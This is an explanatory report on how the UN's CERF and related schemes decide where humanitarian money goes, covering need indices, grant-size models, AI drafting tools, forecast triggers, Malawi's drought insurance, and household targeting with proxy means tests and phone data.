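But fighting also affects the other components. INFORM Risk includes the intensity of current conflict, and INFORM Severity uses counts of violent events and deaths from ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world. According to ACLED's *Enabling the UN Central Emergency Response Fund to allocate funding*, CERF has used ACLED data since 2023, both through INFORM Severity and directly in the third component.

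Suppose a new war raises the conflict part of the third component by 30 points, INFORM Severity by 12 and INFORM Risk by 6. The index goes up by 3.3 + 4 + 2, or 9.3 points, nearly three times the direct effect. Some of this overlap is deliberate, since OCHA says it included a measure of changes in conflict to give conflict more weight. This may be justified, because war destroys clinics and markets and blocks the roads that aid uses. Still, finding the total weight of conflict would mean tracing it through more than 90 indicators.

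The overlap also makes some errors worse. If observers can't reach a war zone and ACLED records too few deaths, two of the three components may both be too low, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

By contrast, the index can respond too little to hunger. If the food insecurity component jumps from 40 to 100 in a peaceful country, this directly adds only 6.7 points to the index. The other components should also rise as the crisis deepens, but INFORM updates its Risk index only every six months and its Severity index monthly. CERF's staff may hear about a fast-moving famine by phone before it has much effect on the score.

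The formula has changed since 2018, when OCHA described an index that combined six weighted measures. A country's score from that year is not directly comparable with its score now, and a long-run chart of scores would reflect changes in the method as well as in the world.

### Measuring neglect

A high score shows that a country needs help, but donors may already be paying for that help. CERF's staff therefore compare the index with funding coverage, which is the money received divided by the money required. The data come mainly from OCHA's Financial Tracking Service, where donors, agencies and charities report their contributions. Staff plot each country on a chart, with need on one axis and coverage on the other.

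A country's funding coverage depends on how much its response plan requires as well as how much donors give. If a plan requires $500 million and donors have given $100 million, coverage is 20%. If the UN then narrows the plan to the most urgent $250 million, coverage doubles to 40%, and the crisis looks less neglected even though donors have given no more money. The UN has been narrowing its plans in this way since 2025. Cutting every plan by the same proportion would keep countries in the same order, but uneven cuts could change it. Countries without a formal plan have no recorded requirement, so they don't appear on the chart and staff have to judge their funding by other means.

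Coverage has also become less useful for distinguishing between crises, because almost all of them are short of money. By ACLED's count in April 2026, 21 of 30 crises with published plans had received less than a quarter of the funding they required.

The chart also doesn't show how to weigh need against neglect. If country A scores 75 and has 35% of its funding, while country B scores 65 and has 15%, someone has to decide whether A's 10 extra points of need outweigh B's 20-point shortfall in coverage. OCHA calls this a puzzle with "no right or unique solution". Its staff deal with it through the grouped ranking and the consultations, so people make the most important trade-off in the process, using the two figures as a guide.

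### From a ranking to an amount

Once staff have a list of countries, a standard formula sets a starting amount for each one. The formula accounts for how much money the response needs and how underfunded it is, and includes a guaranteed baseline so that no grant is too small to be useful. Staff may then adjust the result by hand to fit local circumstances. OCHA's paper lists these elements but does not give the size of the baseline or the weight of each factor.

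A hypothetical formula shows how estimates of funding gaps affect allocations. Suppose a fund has $150 million for 12 countries. It gives each country a baseline of $5 million, which uses $60 million, and divides the other $90 million in proportion to each country's funding gap. A country with 10% of the combined gap gets $5 million plus $9 million, or $14 million. A country with 1% of the gap gets $5.9 million.

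Now suppose the baseline is $8 million. That leaves the fund only $54 million to divide, so the first country gets $13.4 million and the second gets $8.5 million. The small crisis gets nearly 50% more than before, at the expense of the large ones. Either baseline is defensible. A small response may be able to spend $8 million well, while the same amount would make little difference to a huge one. But someone in the first country might reasonably object that her country has ten times the shortfall and gets less than twice the money.

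Manual adjustment lets staff account for facts the formula misses, such as a closed border that would prevent agencies from spending the grant. It also lets them favour a country for reasons they would not want to write down. Readers can't tell which happened unless they see the amount before and after the adjustment.

### Learning grant sizes from past grants

For rapid response, CERF's staff need a figure quickly, often before anyone has done a full assessment. They use dashboards to find similar past emergencies and regression models to estimate a typical range for the grant. The models have four inputs: the type of emergency, the total cost of responding to it, the number of people agencies plan to help, and the country's score on the CERF index. The data go back to 2014. According to ACLED, CERF is also working on a separate model for conflicts.

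The index is one of the inputs, so its weaknesses also affect the suggested grants. A country whose index score is too low because it has no Severity score may get a lower suggested grant.

The UK Government Actuary's Department and the Centre for Disaster Protection, which assesses plans for disaster finance, reviewed the model. OCHA quotes their verdict that the model was "well documented and fit for purpose" and says the fund has adopted all their recommendations, but doesn't list them. The department's *Model quality assurance* explains that its reviews generally check that calculations work, that data and assumptions suit the purpose, and that the documentation is sound. Such outside checks can catch a faulty formula or a badly chosen dataset, and few aid organisations could do this work with their own staff.

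The model also appears in a 2025 article by Nicolas Rost, *A Simple Model to Facilitate Fast Humanitarian Funding*, in the peer-reviewed journal *Disasters*. Other researchers can therefore examine the method, but the article isn't an independent evaluation, since The Loop's *Articles by Nicolas Rost* lists him as CERF's head of programme.

The main difficulty, which neither check can resolve, is that this model, like any that predicts funding, can reproduce past neglect. Suppose, to simplify, that past grants averaged $40 per person for floods and $25 per person for displacement. For 200,000 people, the model would suggest $8 million after a flood and $5 million after a mass displacement. The difference might be justified because flood relief needs boats and helicopters, or it might exist because floods got more television coverage, and the model can't distinguish between the two.

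The difference can then reinforce itself. If CERF follows the suggestion and pays $5 million, that grant joins the data when staff next update the model, making the lower figure look even more normal. Emergencies for which nobody requested help never enter the record of grants, so the model isn't trained on them, even those that deserved a grant. Applicants also supply two of the inputs, the cost of the response and the number of people to help, so the suggestion will tend to be low for a country team that has learned to ask for little and high for one that inflates its plan.

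There is still a reasonable case for using the model. Officials under pressure might otherwise give more to the crisis with the best-connected advocates, and a reference range makes that harder to do unnoticed. OCHA treats the range as one of several inputs, which also include access, local costs and the availability of other funds. When CERF itself is short of cash, it can consistently choose the lower end of each range, so responses to identical floods in different years may receive different amounts.

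To find out which past funding patterns the model preserves, analysts could compare its suggestions with a later measure of need that doesn't depend on past funding, such as how many people in each emergency still lacked food or clean water after the grant ran out. If displacement crises regularly left more need unmet than floods did, CERF would have grounds to give them more than the model suggests. This comparison would require better follow-up data than many emergencies produce.

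### AI in the paperwork

CERF also uses AI to prepare documents. For rapid response, a custom-made tool can draft the standard recommendation that goes to the Emergency Relief Coordinator. OCHA says this saves hours of work. The paper's account of this step includes the tool in the October 2025 version but not in the 2023 version.

CERF's staff decide what to recommend before the tool produces a draft, which limits the harm it can do. But the draft is part of what the Coordinator reads before he decides, so a missing caveat or a wrong number could still affect the outcome. An official who has just worked on the case is well placed to catch a wrong number but less likely to notice a missing paragraph. OCHA gives no figures on how often staff correct the drafts.

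Language models also help staff monitor emerging crises by summarising public information. OCHA says the summaries include references so that staff can check the sources, but the references can't reveal a crisis that a summary leaves out.

AI review of project proposals would come closer to deciding who gets money. Slalom, the consulting firm that built a trial system for OCHA, says a small team there had to review more than 100 long proposals a year. Slalom and the UN Emerging Technologies Lab built the prototype in less than three weeks, according to the firm. It extracts the main topics from each proposal and scores how close they are to OCHA's priority initiatives. Slalom says the tool can process documents in seconds.

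Slalom doesn't date the work, and it mentions OCHA but not CERF, so the prototype may have been unrelated to the fund. Slalom also reports no comparison with human reviewers and doesn't say whether OCHA used the system. The firm says it followed responsible AI practices to remove bias, but it describes no test and gives no result.

Under this scoring method, a proposal can be close to a priority because it describes a good project or because its author knows the right vocabulary. According to InterAction's *UN Humanitarian Funding Mechanisms* (2026), a guide to the UN's pooled funds, reviewers in the country funds look for quality, relevance, cost-effectiveness and fit with the strategy. A measure of distance between topics might help with relevance and fit, but it can't show whether a well is in the right place or costs too much. It could also penalise a local charity that writes plainly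 about work it does well.

### What an outsider can check

OCHA says the results of its analysis do not become funding decisions "in an automated or mechanistic way". (It makes an exception for grants triggered by a forecast, a process it calls "more or less automated".) The claim is plausible for the underfunded rounds, where the procedure leaves room for judgement at almost every step, but it is hard to test.

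Outsiders can check much of this. CERF calculates the index from public sources and publishes its weights, so a patient analyst could rebuild most of it. The countries, amounts and summary reasons are also public. The UN's internal auditors, OIOS, have examined the separate pooled funds for countries and regions. The documentation has small gaps, though. OCHA's 2025 paper gives the number of indicators in INFORM Risk as over 80 in one passage and over 50 in a table.

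A reader would need to follow each country through the process to see how much the tools influence the result. Suppose a country starts in the second tier, the formula gives it $9 million, staff recommend $12 million because a road has reopened, and the Coordinator approves $10 million. With these facts for every country, anyone could count the overrides and check whether they favoured particular regions or allies. OCHA's methodology papers commit the fund to publishing the decision and its rationale, but not the steps before it. The published explanations could therefore look similar whether the fund always followed its index or largely ignored it.

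People using their discretion also consider factors other than need. CERF's procedure takes into account whether agencies can spend the money, how much cash the fund has and whether a country received a grant in the last round, although CERF describes its allocations as "100% need-based". These considerations are sensible, but they mean that a country can be left out for reasons unrelated to how much its people are suffering.

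The Emergency Relief Coordinator makes the decision and cannot shift the blame for it to the index or the eight agencies. The agencies are the most likely to spot a bad score, because they see the analysis and have staff in the countries being compared. A local charity in a country that CERF passed over does not see the analysis and has no staff in the other countries.

### When the donor chooses the countries

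An index can guide only the money that its users are free to allocate. *US pledges 2 billion in new UN model* (The Jakarta Post, 2025) reported on 30 December 2025 that the United States would give $2 billion through OCHA for 17 countries that Washington had chosen. Fletcher said that Yemen, Afghanistan and Gaza, all priorities for the UN, would get none of it and that he would look for other donors. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that CERF would also receive part of the money.

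Money with such conditions is earmarked, and whether it belongs in a pooled fund has been disputed. Devex's *State channeling much of aid via UN Office for Coordination* (2026) reported critics' complaint that the United States had presented the money as part of OCHA's long-standing pooling of donations, when in practice it was tightly earmarked. InterAction describes separate sub-accounts that track the American money inside the country funds. The full terms are hard to check because the memorandum between OCHA and the US government is confidential (Murphy, *Further Details on US 2 billion contribution to UN Programs*, 2026).

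A donor's earmark changes how a fund is divided only when the unrestricted money is less than the planned share of the countries the donor excludes. Suppose a fund has $100 million and plans, based on its index and consultations, to give $50 million to country A, $30 million to B and $20 million to C. If a donor who supplied $60 million forbids spending any of it in C, the manager can pay C's $20 million out of the other $40 million, and every country gets the planned amount. But if the donor supplied $90 million, only $10 million is left for C, which loses half its share however high its score.

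The American pledge was large enough that being left out of it mattered. Divided equally, $2 billion would come to as much as $118 million for each of the 17 countries, while CERF's October 2026 round averaged $12.5 million per place. That round included Afghanistan, Yemen and the occupied Palestinian territory, the three places the first American pledge had left out. Even if CERF had given them the entire $150 million, they would have received an average of only $50 million each.

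CERF's method makes this kind of compensation more likely, because a country that a big donor avoids will tend to have low coverage. The drawback is that the fund's other donors pay to fill a gap that one government made, and that government may feel less pressure to fill it.

A CERF grant may also lead governments to give more. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Pooled funds catalyse funding* (2026) reports that individual governments often increase their funding to a country after CERF has supported it. Some of that increase could arise because CERF and governments are responding to the same worsening crisis. Dellmuth and Rost (2026), in *How United Nations humanitarian funds can unlock more aid*, add that governments often weigh strategic considerations as well as need. Rost is the CERF official who wrote about the grant-size model, so he has an interest in the finding that CERF grants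 attract more aid. If that finding holds, a mistake in the index could have a larger effect than the size of the fund suggests, because governments would also give more to the wrong country.

The dispute grew in May 2026, when the United States and OCHA announced another $1.8 billion. Irwin Loy reported in *Who Should Run Pooled Funds?*, a New Humanitarian newsletter on allAfrica, that large agencies had received most of the first $2 billion while local organisations were largely sidelined. UN agencies and international charities blamed the six-month spending limit, which the second round extended to 12 months. Others pointed to closed registration, recipient lists drawn up in advance and rules that excluded some local groups outright. A score for how much a country needs help would not capture any of these problems.

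The State Department has said it eventually wants to send all its humanitarian money through the UN's pooled funds, but it hasn't done so yet. In June 2026 it announced more than $1 billion for WFP and UNICEF, according to Global Issues' *US makes $1 billion contribution to UN child rights and food agencies* (2026).

Paul Spiegel, who chairs a commission on health and conflict for the medical journal *The Lancet*, questions whether OCHA should run such funds at all. He told The New Humanitarian that most of the money had previously gone to UN agencies and then to international charities that belonged to the same coordinating teams, so "it looks like the deck was stacked". His commission proposes a global pooled fund that no single body, including the UN, would control. That could reduce the conflict of interest among agencies that both advise on grants and receive them. A government could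 still attach a list of 17 countries to its contribution, unless the new fund refused the money.

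## Releasing money on a forecast

CERF's staff can spend weeks comparing neglected crises, but they may have only a few days to act before a cyclone hits. The fund and its partners therefore agree in advance on a forecast trigger, a plan for acting on it and a sum of money. Aid workers call this approach anticipatory action, and OCHA calls the written agreement a framework.

The plan has to fit the warning time. Farmers who hear of a drought two months ahead can plant a hardier crop, but a family with three days' notice of a storm can do little more than buy food, move its animals and leave.

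CERF pays only for carrying out the plan. Its handbook excludes preparations such as registering people and storing supplies (CERF, 2025), so agencies have to find other donors for the work that makes a fast payment possible.

### Setting a trigger

A team of agencies in the country first chooses a hazard that forecasters can predict, usually drought, flood or storm. It then sets a minimum severity, expressed as a return period, which is the average number of years between events at least that severe. A one-in-five-year flood has a 20% chance of happening in any given year. CERF normally funds frameworks for events with return periods of three to five years, because its mandate covers extraordinary shocks rather than the problems of every rainy season.

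Next the team picks an indicator, such as rainfall or river level, and a threshold for it. OCHA looks for data that are easy to obtain and use and that go back far enough to test. Its Centre for Humanitarian Data reviews the proposal, and the senior UN official in the country and the Emergency Relief Coordinator endorse the final framework. CERF bases the amount on the needs that past shocks of the same kind caused in that country and on its own past grants for them, so this method too can repeat past neglect.

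*The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage trigger that the UN used on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in 2020. The first stage required a better than 50% chance, ten days ahead, that the river would exceed its one-in-five-year flow for three days running. When forecasts met that condition on 4 July, WFP began phoning households to check its lists. The second stage required a five-day forecast of water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. Forecasts met this condition on 11 July, which committed the money. The design allows low-cost preparation to start on an early, uncertain forecast but delays the main spending until a firmer one.

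### Hits, misses and false alarms

Analysts test a proposed trigger by running it over past seasons. They count a hit if the trigger would have fired and a drought followed, a miss if a drought came but the trigger would not have fired, and a false alarm if it would have fired but no drought followed.

Suppose the records cover 20 seasons, four of them with droughts, and each activation costs $1 million. The table compares three thresholds for the same forecast. The last two columns give the net benefit over all 20 seasons, first if each hit avoids $4 million of losses and then if it avoids $2.5 million.

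| Trigger | Activations | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Net benefit at $4m | Net benefit at $2.5m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | $6m | $3m |
| Middle | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | $7m | $2.5m |
| Loose | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | $8m | $2m |

The loose trigger does best when each hit avoids $4 million of losses, and the strict one when each hit avoids $2.5 million, although the forecast is equally good in both cases. Each step to a looser trigger adds three activations and one hit, so it costs $3 million more and is worthwhile only if the extra hit avoids more than $3 million of losses. At exactly $3 million, all three triggers produce a net benefit of $4 million.

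More generally, suppose acting costs C whether or not the shock comes, and avoids a loss of L if it does. If the shock has probability p, the expected gain from acting is pL − C, so acting is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L. If C is $1 million and L is $4 million, the agency should act when the probability exceeds 25%. If L is $2.5 million, the threshold is 40%. In the example, a third of the activations that a looser trigger adds are hits, so loosening it is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

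With L at $2.5 million, the loose trigger does worse than the strict one, because the activations it adds cost more than they save. An agency that looked only at averages could miss this, because half of the loose trigger's activations are hits, which is better than 40%, and the trigger still comes out ahead overall.

The rule treats a false alarm as pure waste, but cash helps poor families even if no flood comes. If a false alarm still produces a benefit B, the threshold falls to (C − B)/(L − B). With B at $500,000 and L at $2.5 million, the threshold drops from 40% to 25%, and the loose trigger becomes the best of the three, with a net benefit of $4 million. A small budget is a reason to set the threshold higher. If a fund has set aside enough for one activation in two years, a false alarm in the first year leaves nothing for a drought in the second.

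A limit on how often the trigger may fire can override this calculation. In the example, the strict trigger fires once every ten years, the middle one every four years and the loose one every two and a half. A fund that accepted only triggers firing every three to five years would choose the middle one, even though it is not the best at either value of a hit.

Four droughts are also too few to measure a trigger's accuracy well. A trigger that catches only half of all droughts would still have a 31% chance of catching at least three of these four. An analyst who tries dozens of thresholds on the same 20 seasons and keeps the best one may have picked a threshold that did well by chance. Setting aside some seasons for a final test helps, but it leaves even fewer droughts to count, and outside reviewers have no additional droughts to test against.

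### Cyclone Chido and the activations of 2025

When Cyclone Chido approached Mozambique in December 2024, the country's framework for cyclones was not ready. Two days before landfall, the Emergency Relief Coordinator approved $4 million on the condition that sustained winds at landfall reached at least 118 km/h. The winds reached that speed, and CERF released the grant within hours. OCHA classes the grant as rapid response because the money moved after the storm struck. The wind condition protected the fund from paying for a storm that might weaken at sea, but it also meant the money came too late to help families prepare in the two days before landfall.

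A smaller scheme did act before the storm. The international Red Cross federation (IFRC, 2024) reports that an alert from Mozambique's weather service activated the plan on 12 December, three days before landfall. The plan had a budget of about 550,000 Swiss francs to help 10,000 people.

Even when CERF approves money quickly in New York, aid can take weeks to reach people. According to CERF's report on the Chido grant, field operations began within two weeks of landfall, compared with nearly two months for earlier grants. Some work started later. ACTED, a charity that UNICEF paid to truck water, began on 10 January, 26 days after the storm. The report is inconsistent about how many people the grant helped. It gives 405,202 people directly reached and says this exceeded a target of 419,411. Elsewhere it gives about 500,000, which is close to the sum of the sector totals, a figure that counts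 twice anyone who received both food and medicine. The agencies held no review meeting afterwards because their staff were overstretched.

OCHA's cyclone framework, *Mozambique* (2025), says a major cyclone has hit the country every other year on average since 2000. That is more often than CERF normally funds, so a trigger set within the fund's usual range cannot release money for every major cyclone. The framework's first test came on 8 March 2025, when Cyclone Jude met the thresholds and CERF immediately allocated $6 million, according to the Anticipation Hub's *OCHA and UN CERF support anticipatory action ahead of Tropical Cyclone Jude*.

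Jude was one of eight activations in 2025. CERF's *Update on the use of the Fund* (2025) reports that together they released close to $38 million by 12 November. The others were for droughts in Afghanistan and Guatemala, cholera in the Democratic Republic of Congo, floods in Nigeria, a typhoon in the Philippines, and Hurricane Melissa in Haiti and Cuba. The response to Melissa shows how much earlier a framework can release money. Haiti's trigger released $4 million on 21 October and Cuba's released $4 million on 24 October, days before the storm arrived. Jamaica also got $4 million, but as a rapid response grant on 28 October, when the hurricane made landfall there.

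A list of activations can't show how good the triggers are, because it leaves out the shocks they missed. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How OCHA's anticipatory approach to predictable shocks is speeding up post-disaster response* describes two such misses from 2024. Before Typhoon Man-yi in the Philippines, the readiness trigger fired, but the action trigger did not fire early enough to leave the 72 hours the plan required. In Bangladesh, Cyclone Remal never met the threshold but did enough damage that CERF paid $7.5 million soon after landfall. In both cases the agencies still used the projects they had prepared, and in Bangladesh this halved the usual time to pay.

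### Malawi's drought insurance

A trigger can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Basis risk is the risk that a trigger or insurance model does not match actual conditions. This problem has occurred twice in Malawi. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, describes the earlier scheme, which based payments on a national average of drought. It never paid, despite droughts, because enough rain always fell elsewhere in the country to keep the average above the threshold.

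For the 2015–16 season, Malawi bought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency with its own insurance company. The government paid a $4.7 million premium for up to $30 million of cover. The insurer's model, Africa RiskView, used satellite measurements of rainfall to estimate whether a reference crop had received enough water. It then estimated how many people a shortfall would affect and what helping them would cost. The policy would pay out only if the estimated number of people affected exceeded 1.39 million.

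The season brought heavy rain broken by long, hot dry spells. Halfway through, the model estimated that about 2 million people were affected. Then the rain returned, and its final estimate was 20,594, far too few for a payout. The president declared an emergency in April 2016, and in May an official assessment, supported by UN agencies and charities, found 6.5 million people in need of food. The model also placed the affected people in two central districts, while the field studies found the worst damage in the south.

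e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), by a group of consultants, says Malawi's technical team disputed the result in April. The insurer first checked the rainfall data, which agreed with measurements on the ground, and found that the model had worked as designed. In August, researchers from a university in Lilongwe surveyed households across the country and found the error. African Risk Capacity (2016) explained that the model assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, while many farmers had switched to a variety that takes 90. Reeves puts the faster variety at 60% of the maize planted.

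Because of those few weeks, the maize in the model was still growing when the rain returned and could recover, while much of the maize in the fields had gone without water when it most needed it and had no time left to recover. With the crop corrected, the model counted about 2 million people, above the threshold. The insurer amended the policy and in November announced a payout of about $8.1 million.

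Malawi received the payout in January 2017. Its plan had assumed the money would arrive in May 2016, so that food distribution could start by August. The government proposed spending $2.4 million on cash transfers, $2.6 million on beans and other pulses, and $3.1 million on refilling its grain reserves. The whole drought response was expected to cost $395 million, so the payout would have covered only 2% of it even if it had arrived on time.

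African Risk Capacity concluded that its model was sound and that one input was wrong. Reeves argues that the model was also flawed, because it ignored rising food prices and the damage that earlier floods and droughts had done to people's ability to cope. The corrected count was still less than a third of the official one, but the model estimates only the effect of the drought, and Reeves himself says the two counts are not directly comparable. Even if the insurer is right about its model, a single outdated assumption about seed caused it to miss a national emergency.

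Testing on past seasons would not have caught the mistake. Reeves reports that the insurer's interim analysis blamed it partly on a focus on matching historical droughts, for which the older maize may well have been the right crop to assume. A model can reproduce past droughts accurately and still be wrong about what farmers grow now. The insurer and the government had agreed on the crop, so neither could blame the other entirely.

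People discovered the error because Malawi had its own count of hungry people to compare with the model's. It also had officials willing to dispute the result, a university that could survey farmers, and journalists who took up the story. In a country where food assessments have stopped, the model's count of 20,594 might never have been corrected.

Malawi did not renew its policy for the next season. Kenya also dropped out after paying $9 million a year for two years and receiving nothing, and then had a drought that would have triggered a payout. e-Pact found more satisfaction in Mauritania, which paid a premium of about $1.4 million, received $6.3 million in January 2015 and fed 50,000 households over the following months. Malawi later insured itself again and received $11.2 million in August 2024 after another drought, as AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million* (2024)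 reports.

### Is it the timing or the cash?

An early payment gives a family both money and time, so a study has to separate their effects to show that the forecast was worth having. The 2020 activation in Bangladesh provides good evidence about the money. WFP sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka each, about two weeks' spending on food. More than half received it on 14 July, three days before the predicted flood peak at the main gauge. On average, the cash arrived seven days before the local peak. After the 2019 floods, similar payments had taken 100 days.

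To move that fast, WFP used only one of 16 mobile-money companies, bKash. It tried to reach 40,000 households and spoke to 38,000, but it could pay only those with a working bKash account. Pople and colleagues used the families without one as their comparison group. This unplanned comparison was useful because both groups came from the same lists and villages, but the account requirement also left thousands of eligible families without money during one of the worst floods in decades.

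The researchers surveyed 9,038 households by phone 10 to 12 weeks later. Children in paid households were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and adults reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. In a smaller survey in December, paid households were 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. They had also evacuated more people and livestock and lost fewer assets.

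The researchers did not assign the cash at random and had no data from before the flood. The paid group was slightly better educated, and 14% of it had received hygiene kits from another UN agency, against 7% of the other group. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could not check for differences in income or wealth. The payment may also have worked partly as a warning. Most importantly, the study compares early cash with no cash, so it can't show that the same money would have done less in October. An earlier draft, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021), reported a small and only marginally significant gain from receiving the cash a day sooner. The abstract of the published version no longer mentions this gain.

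Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, tested the effect of timing by randomly assigning villages to receive the same sum early or late. They surveyed about 6,900 households. Everyone got a flood warning, so the warning can't explain any difference between the groups. In Nepal in 2022, households in 138 villages received about $115 each, and the late group waited until six weeks after the flood peak. In Bangladesh in 2024, households in 300 villages received $41 each, and the late group waited a month.

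Before the late group was paid, the early group scored 1.1 points (2.4%) higher on an index of food consumption, and the share of its households with an acceptable diet was 4.2 percentage points higher. Its members were also less depressed and more satisfied with their lives. Once both groups had their money, the differences disappeared and did not return in the final survey. Christian and colleagues conclude that early cash is better overall, because the early group ate better at first and did not eat worse later.

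That conclusion is more secure for Bangladesh than for Nepal. In Nepal, the surveyors returned about six weeks after the late payment, so they could have missed a brief improvement in the late group's diet that made up for its worse start. In Bangladesh, they returned two weeks after the late payment. The early group was eating better about six weeks after its own payment than a third group that had still received nothing. The trials may also understate the benefit over normal practice, since WFP's cash usually arrives two to three months after a flood.

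The Nepal and Bangladesh trials provide less evidence about forecasts. In Nepal the first payments went out on 11 October, two days after the flood peaked. WFP says the trigger fired three days before severe flooding, while Christian and colleagues date it to the day before the peak. Either way, the "anticipatory" money came too late to help anyone prepare. In Bangladesh the money came two days before the peak. Both trials therefore mainly compare payment within days of the peak with payment after a month or more. An agency with a plan and money in place might get much of the same benefit by paying as soon as it saw the water rise. The evidence that families use earlier cash to evacuate and save their animals comes from the 2020 study, which had no comparison group that was paid later.

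Christian and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of anticipatory and post-flood aid in Nigeria and a study of early transfers during droughts in Niger. They describe the effects of early payment as similar. The people running these programmes have taken part in much of the research. Five of the ten researchers on the Nepal and Bangladesh trials work for WFP, which delivered the cash, and OCHA helped pay for the 2020 study.

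These studies don't provide the numbers needed to apply the C/L rule. They measure meals, mood and lost livestock but don't convert them into a total loss avoided. Flooding followed the forecast in all three cases, so nobody in the studies received money after a false alarm. In the Nepal and Bangladesh trials, recipients in both groups were also chosen before the flood, so the trials could not measure how much aid goes to the wrong families when an agency pays before it can see which houses are flooded.

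### Stopping or changing a trigger

The country team should propose any change to a threshold before the season starts, and the same two officials who approved the framework have to endorse it. CERF usually commits its money for two years, and the Emergency Relief Coordinator can extend that. In November 2025, 9 of the fund's 25 frameworks were under revision and only 11 were active, so revising a trigger may leave a country without automatic cover for a while.

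Under CERF's handbook, the money goes out without further approval once a forecast crosses the threshold, unless the framework provides otherwise. If the forecast stays below the threshold, the framework pays nothing. Officials can still correct a miss by making a rapid response grant, as they did after Cyclone Remal. They have no equivalent remedy for a false alarm unless the framework includes one.

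This bias is sensible if the aid is cash for poor families, who will use it whether or not the flood comes. It makes less sense if a broken gauge is about to trigger a $5 million payment. A framework could name one person who may halt a payment for a short list of technical faults, and release the money if that person has not objected within a few hours. In Bangladesh in 2020, the week between the two stages left time for such checks. A general power to stop payments would be riskier, since it would bring back the delay and lobbying that the trigger was meant to remove.

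Insurance decisions are harder to reopen, because the insurer has to agree to pay money that the contract says it does not owe. African Risk Capacity confirmed to Reeves that it had no set process for reviewing a decision not to pay. A senior Malawian official told him that the insurer's staff had refused a review and that the government had to appeal to the board. The insurer said the two sides had agreed to correct the crop assumed in the model. Germany, one of the insurer's financial backers, did not want the case to set a precedent for negotiating payouts after the fact. Reeves recommends a separate reserve for cases where the model clearly misses a real drought, with a procedure for claiming it. That would have given Malawi's officials a way to pursue their complaint in April. Farmers would still have needed someone to tell them about the policy. Those Reeves interviewed in two districts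 could have told the insurer what they had planted, but they had never heard of the policy.

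## Choosing which areas and households get aid

Once money has reached a country, through a fund's ranking or a forecast trigger, agencies still have to decide which areas and families get it. Governments make the same choice in their cash programmes for the poor, using much the same tools. The best evidence on these tools comes from these programmes, several of which aid donors helped fund or design.

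### Building a proxy means test

Few poor families have payslips, and an applicant who knows that aid depends on income has a reason to underreport it. A proxy means test predicts a household's spending from traits that a visitor can check, instead of relying on the applicant's word.

Surveyors first visit a random sample of households, usually a few thousand, and record each one's traits and what it consumes over a set period. The survey is the expensive part. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of about $10 per household for such a survey in southern Bangladesh and cites national surveys that cost $50 to $500 per household.

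A statistician then finds the weights that bring predicted spending closest to recorded spending. Careful statisticians leave some households out of this step and test the formula on them, because a formula usually fits the data used to create it better than new data.

Next, the agency collects the same traits for every household that might receive aid, through a short questionnaire or from government records, and calculates a score for each one. Finally, it sets a cut-off. It can use a poverty line, or it can rank the households and aid the poorest-scoring first until the money runs out. Under the second method, a family's result depends on how many families the model scored as poorer.

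Suppose the formula predicts monthly spending per person, in dollars, as follows. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Trait | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 70 |
| Each person in the household | −6 |
| Head finished primary school | +5 |
| Cement roof | +12 |
| Owns a car | +9 |

A family of five with a tin roof, whose head finished primary school, scores 70 − 30 + 5 = 45. This is below the cut-off of 50, so the family qualifies for aid. If it also owns a car, it scores 54 and gets nothing. The formula adds nine points for any car, even one that is 25 years old and has no fuel, because car owners in the survey spent more on average.

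The statistician could subtract 0.3 points for each year of the car's age. This family's car would then add only 1.5 points, and the family would qualify with a score of 46.5. But the survey has to include enough old cars to estimate that adjustment, and the formula will always handle some other trait badly.

The family can also sell the car or register it in a cousin's name. Agencies often keep their weights secret to prevent this, but then the family can't find out that it got no aid because of the car.

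### Satellite images and phone records

Where there is no recent household survey, an agency can use satellite data to rank areas by estimated wealth. Analysts train a model on places where surveyors have measured wealth, linking that wealth to features such as built-up land and lights at night. The model then estimates wealth for each square on the rest of the map, and analysts average the estimates, weighted by population, to get a figure for each district.

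The method gives every household in a district the same figure, so it works best where rich and poor live far apart. Aiken and colleagues tested it within three neighbouring sub-districts of Bangladesh to find the poorest 21% of households. Of the households it picked, 24% were in that group, compared with 21% for a lottery.

Phone records can distinguish between neighbours. They show when a subscriber calls, for how long, through which tower and how often she adds credit, but not what she says. Aiken and colleagues turned these records into 1,578 statistics for each phone number. They then used households whose consumption they had surveyed to train a model to identify patterns of phone use associated with low consumption. The most useful patterns included how people topped up their credit, how often they used mobile data and how many different numbers they were in contact with. Once trained,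 such a model can score millions of subscribers without household visits.

### Togo's Novissi programme

Togo was the first well-known case. Its government launched Novissi in April 2020 to send cash to informal workers who lost income to pandemic restrictions. People applied by dialling a code on a phone and received the money on it. When the government and the charity GiveDirectly extended the programme to rural areas, Togo had no registry of poor households for them to work from.

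Choosing recipients took two steps. A map based on satellite images and survey data identified the 100 poorest cantons, which are small administrative areas. A model based on phone records then ranked phone subscribers in those cantons. To train the model, researchers had surveyed thousands of subscribers by phone in September 2020 and matched their answers to their phone records.

*Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) evaluated the method in Togo. The method reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21% compared with the geographic options the government had considered, but increased them by 9 to 35% compared with methods that need a full registry of households. Togo had no such registry, so the second comparison was hypothetical.

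Those percentages are relative changes, and the gains look smaller in absolute terms. In a later re-analysis, Aiken and colleagues simulated a national programme for the poorest 29%. Targeting by phone records missed 50% of the households that should have qualified, only slightly fewer than the 52% missed by giving priority to the poorest cantons. A proxy means test missed 37% and a lottery 71%.

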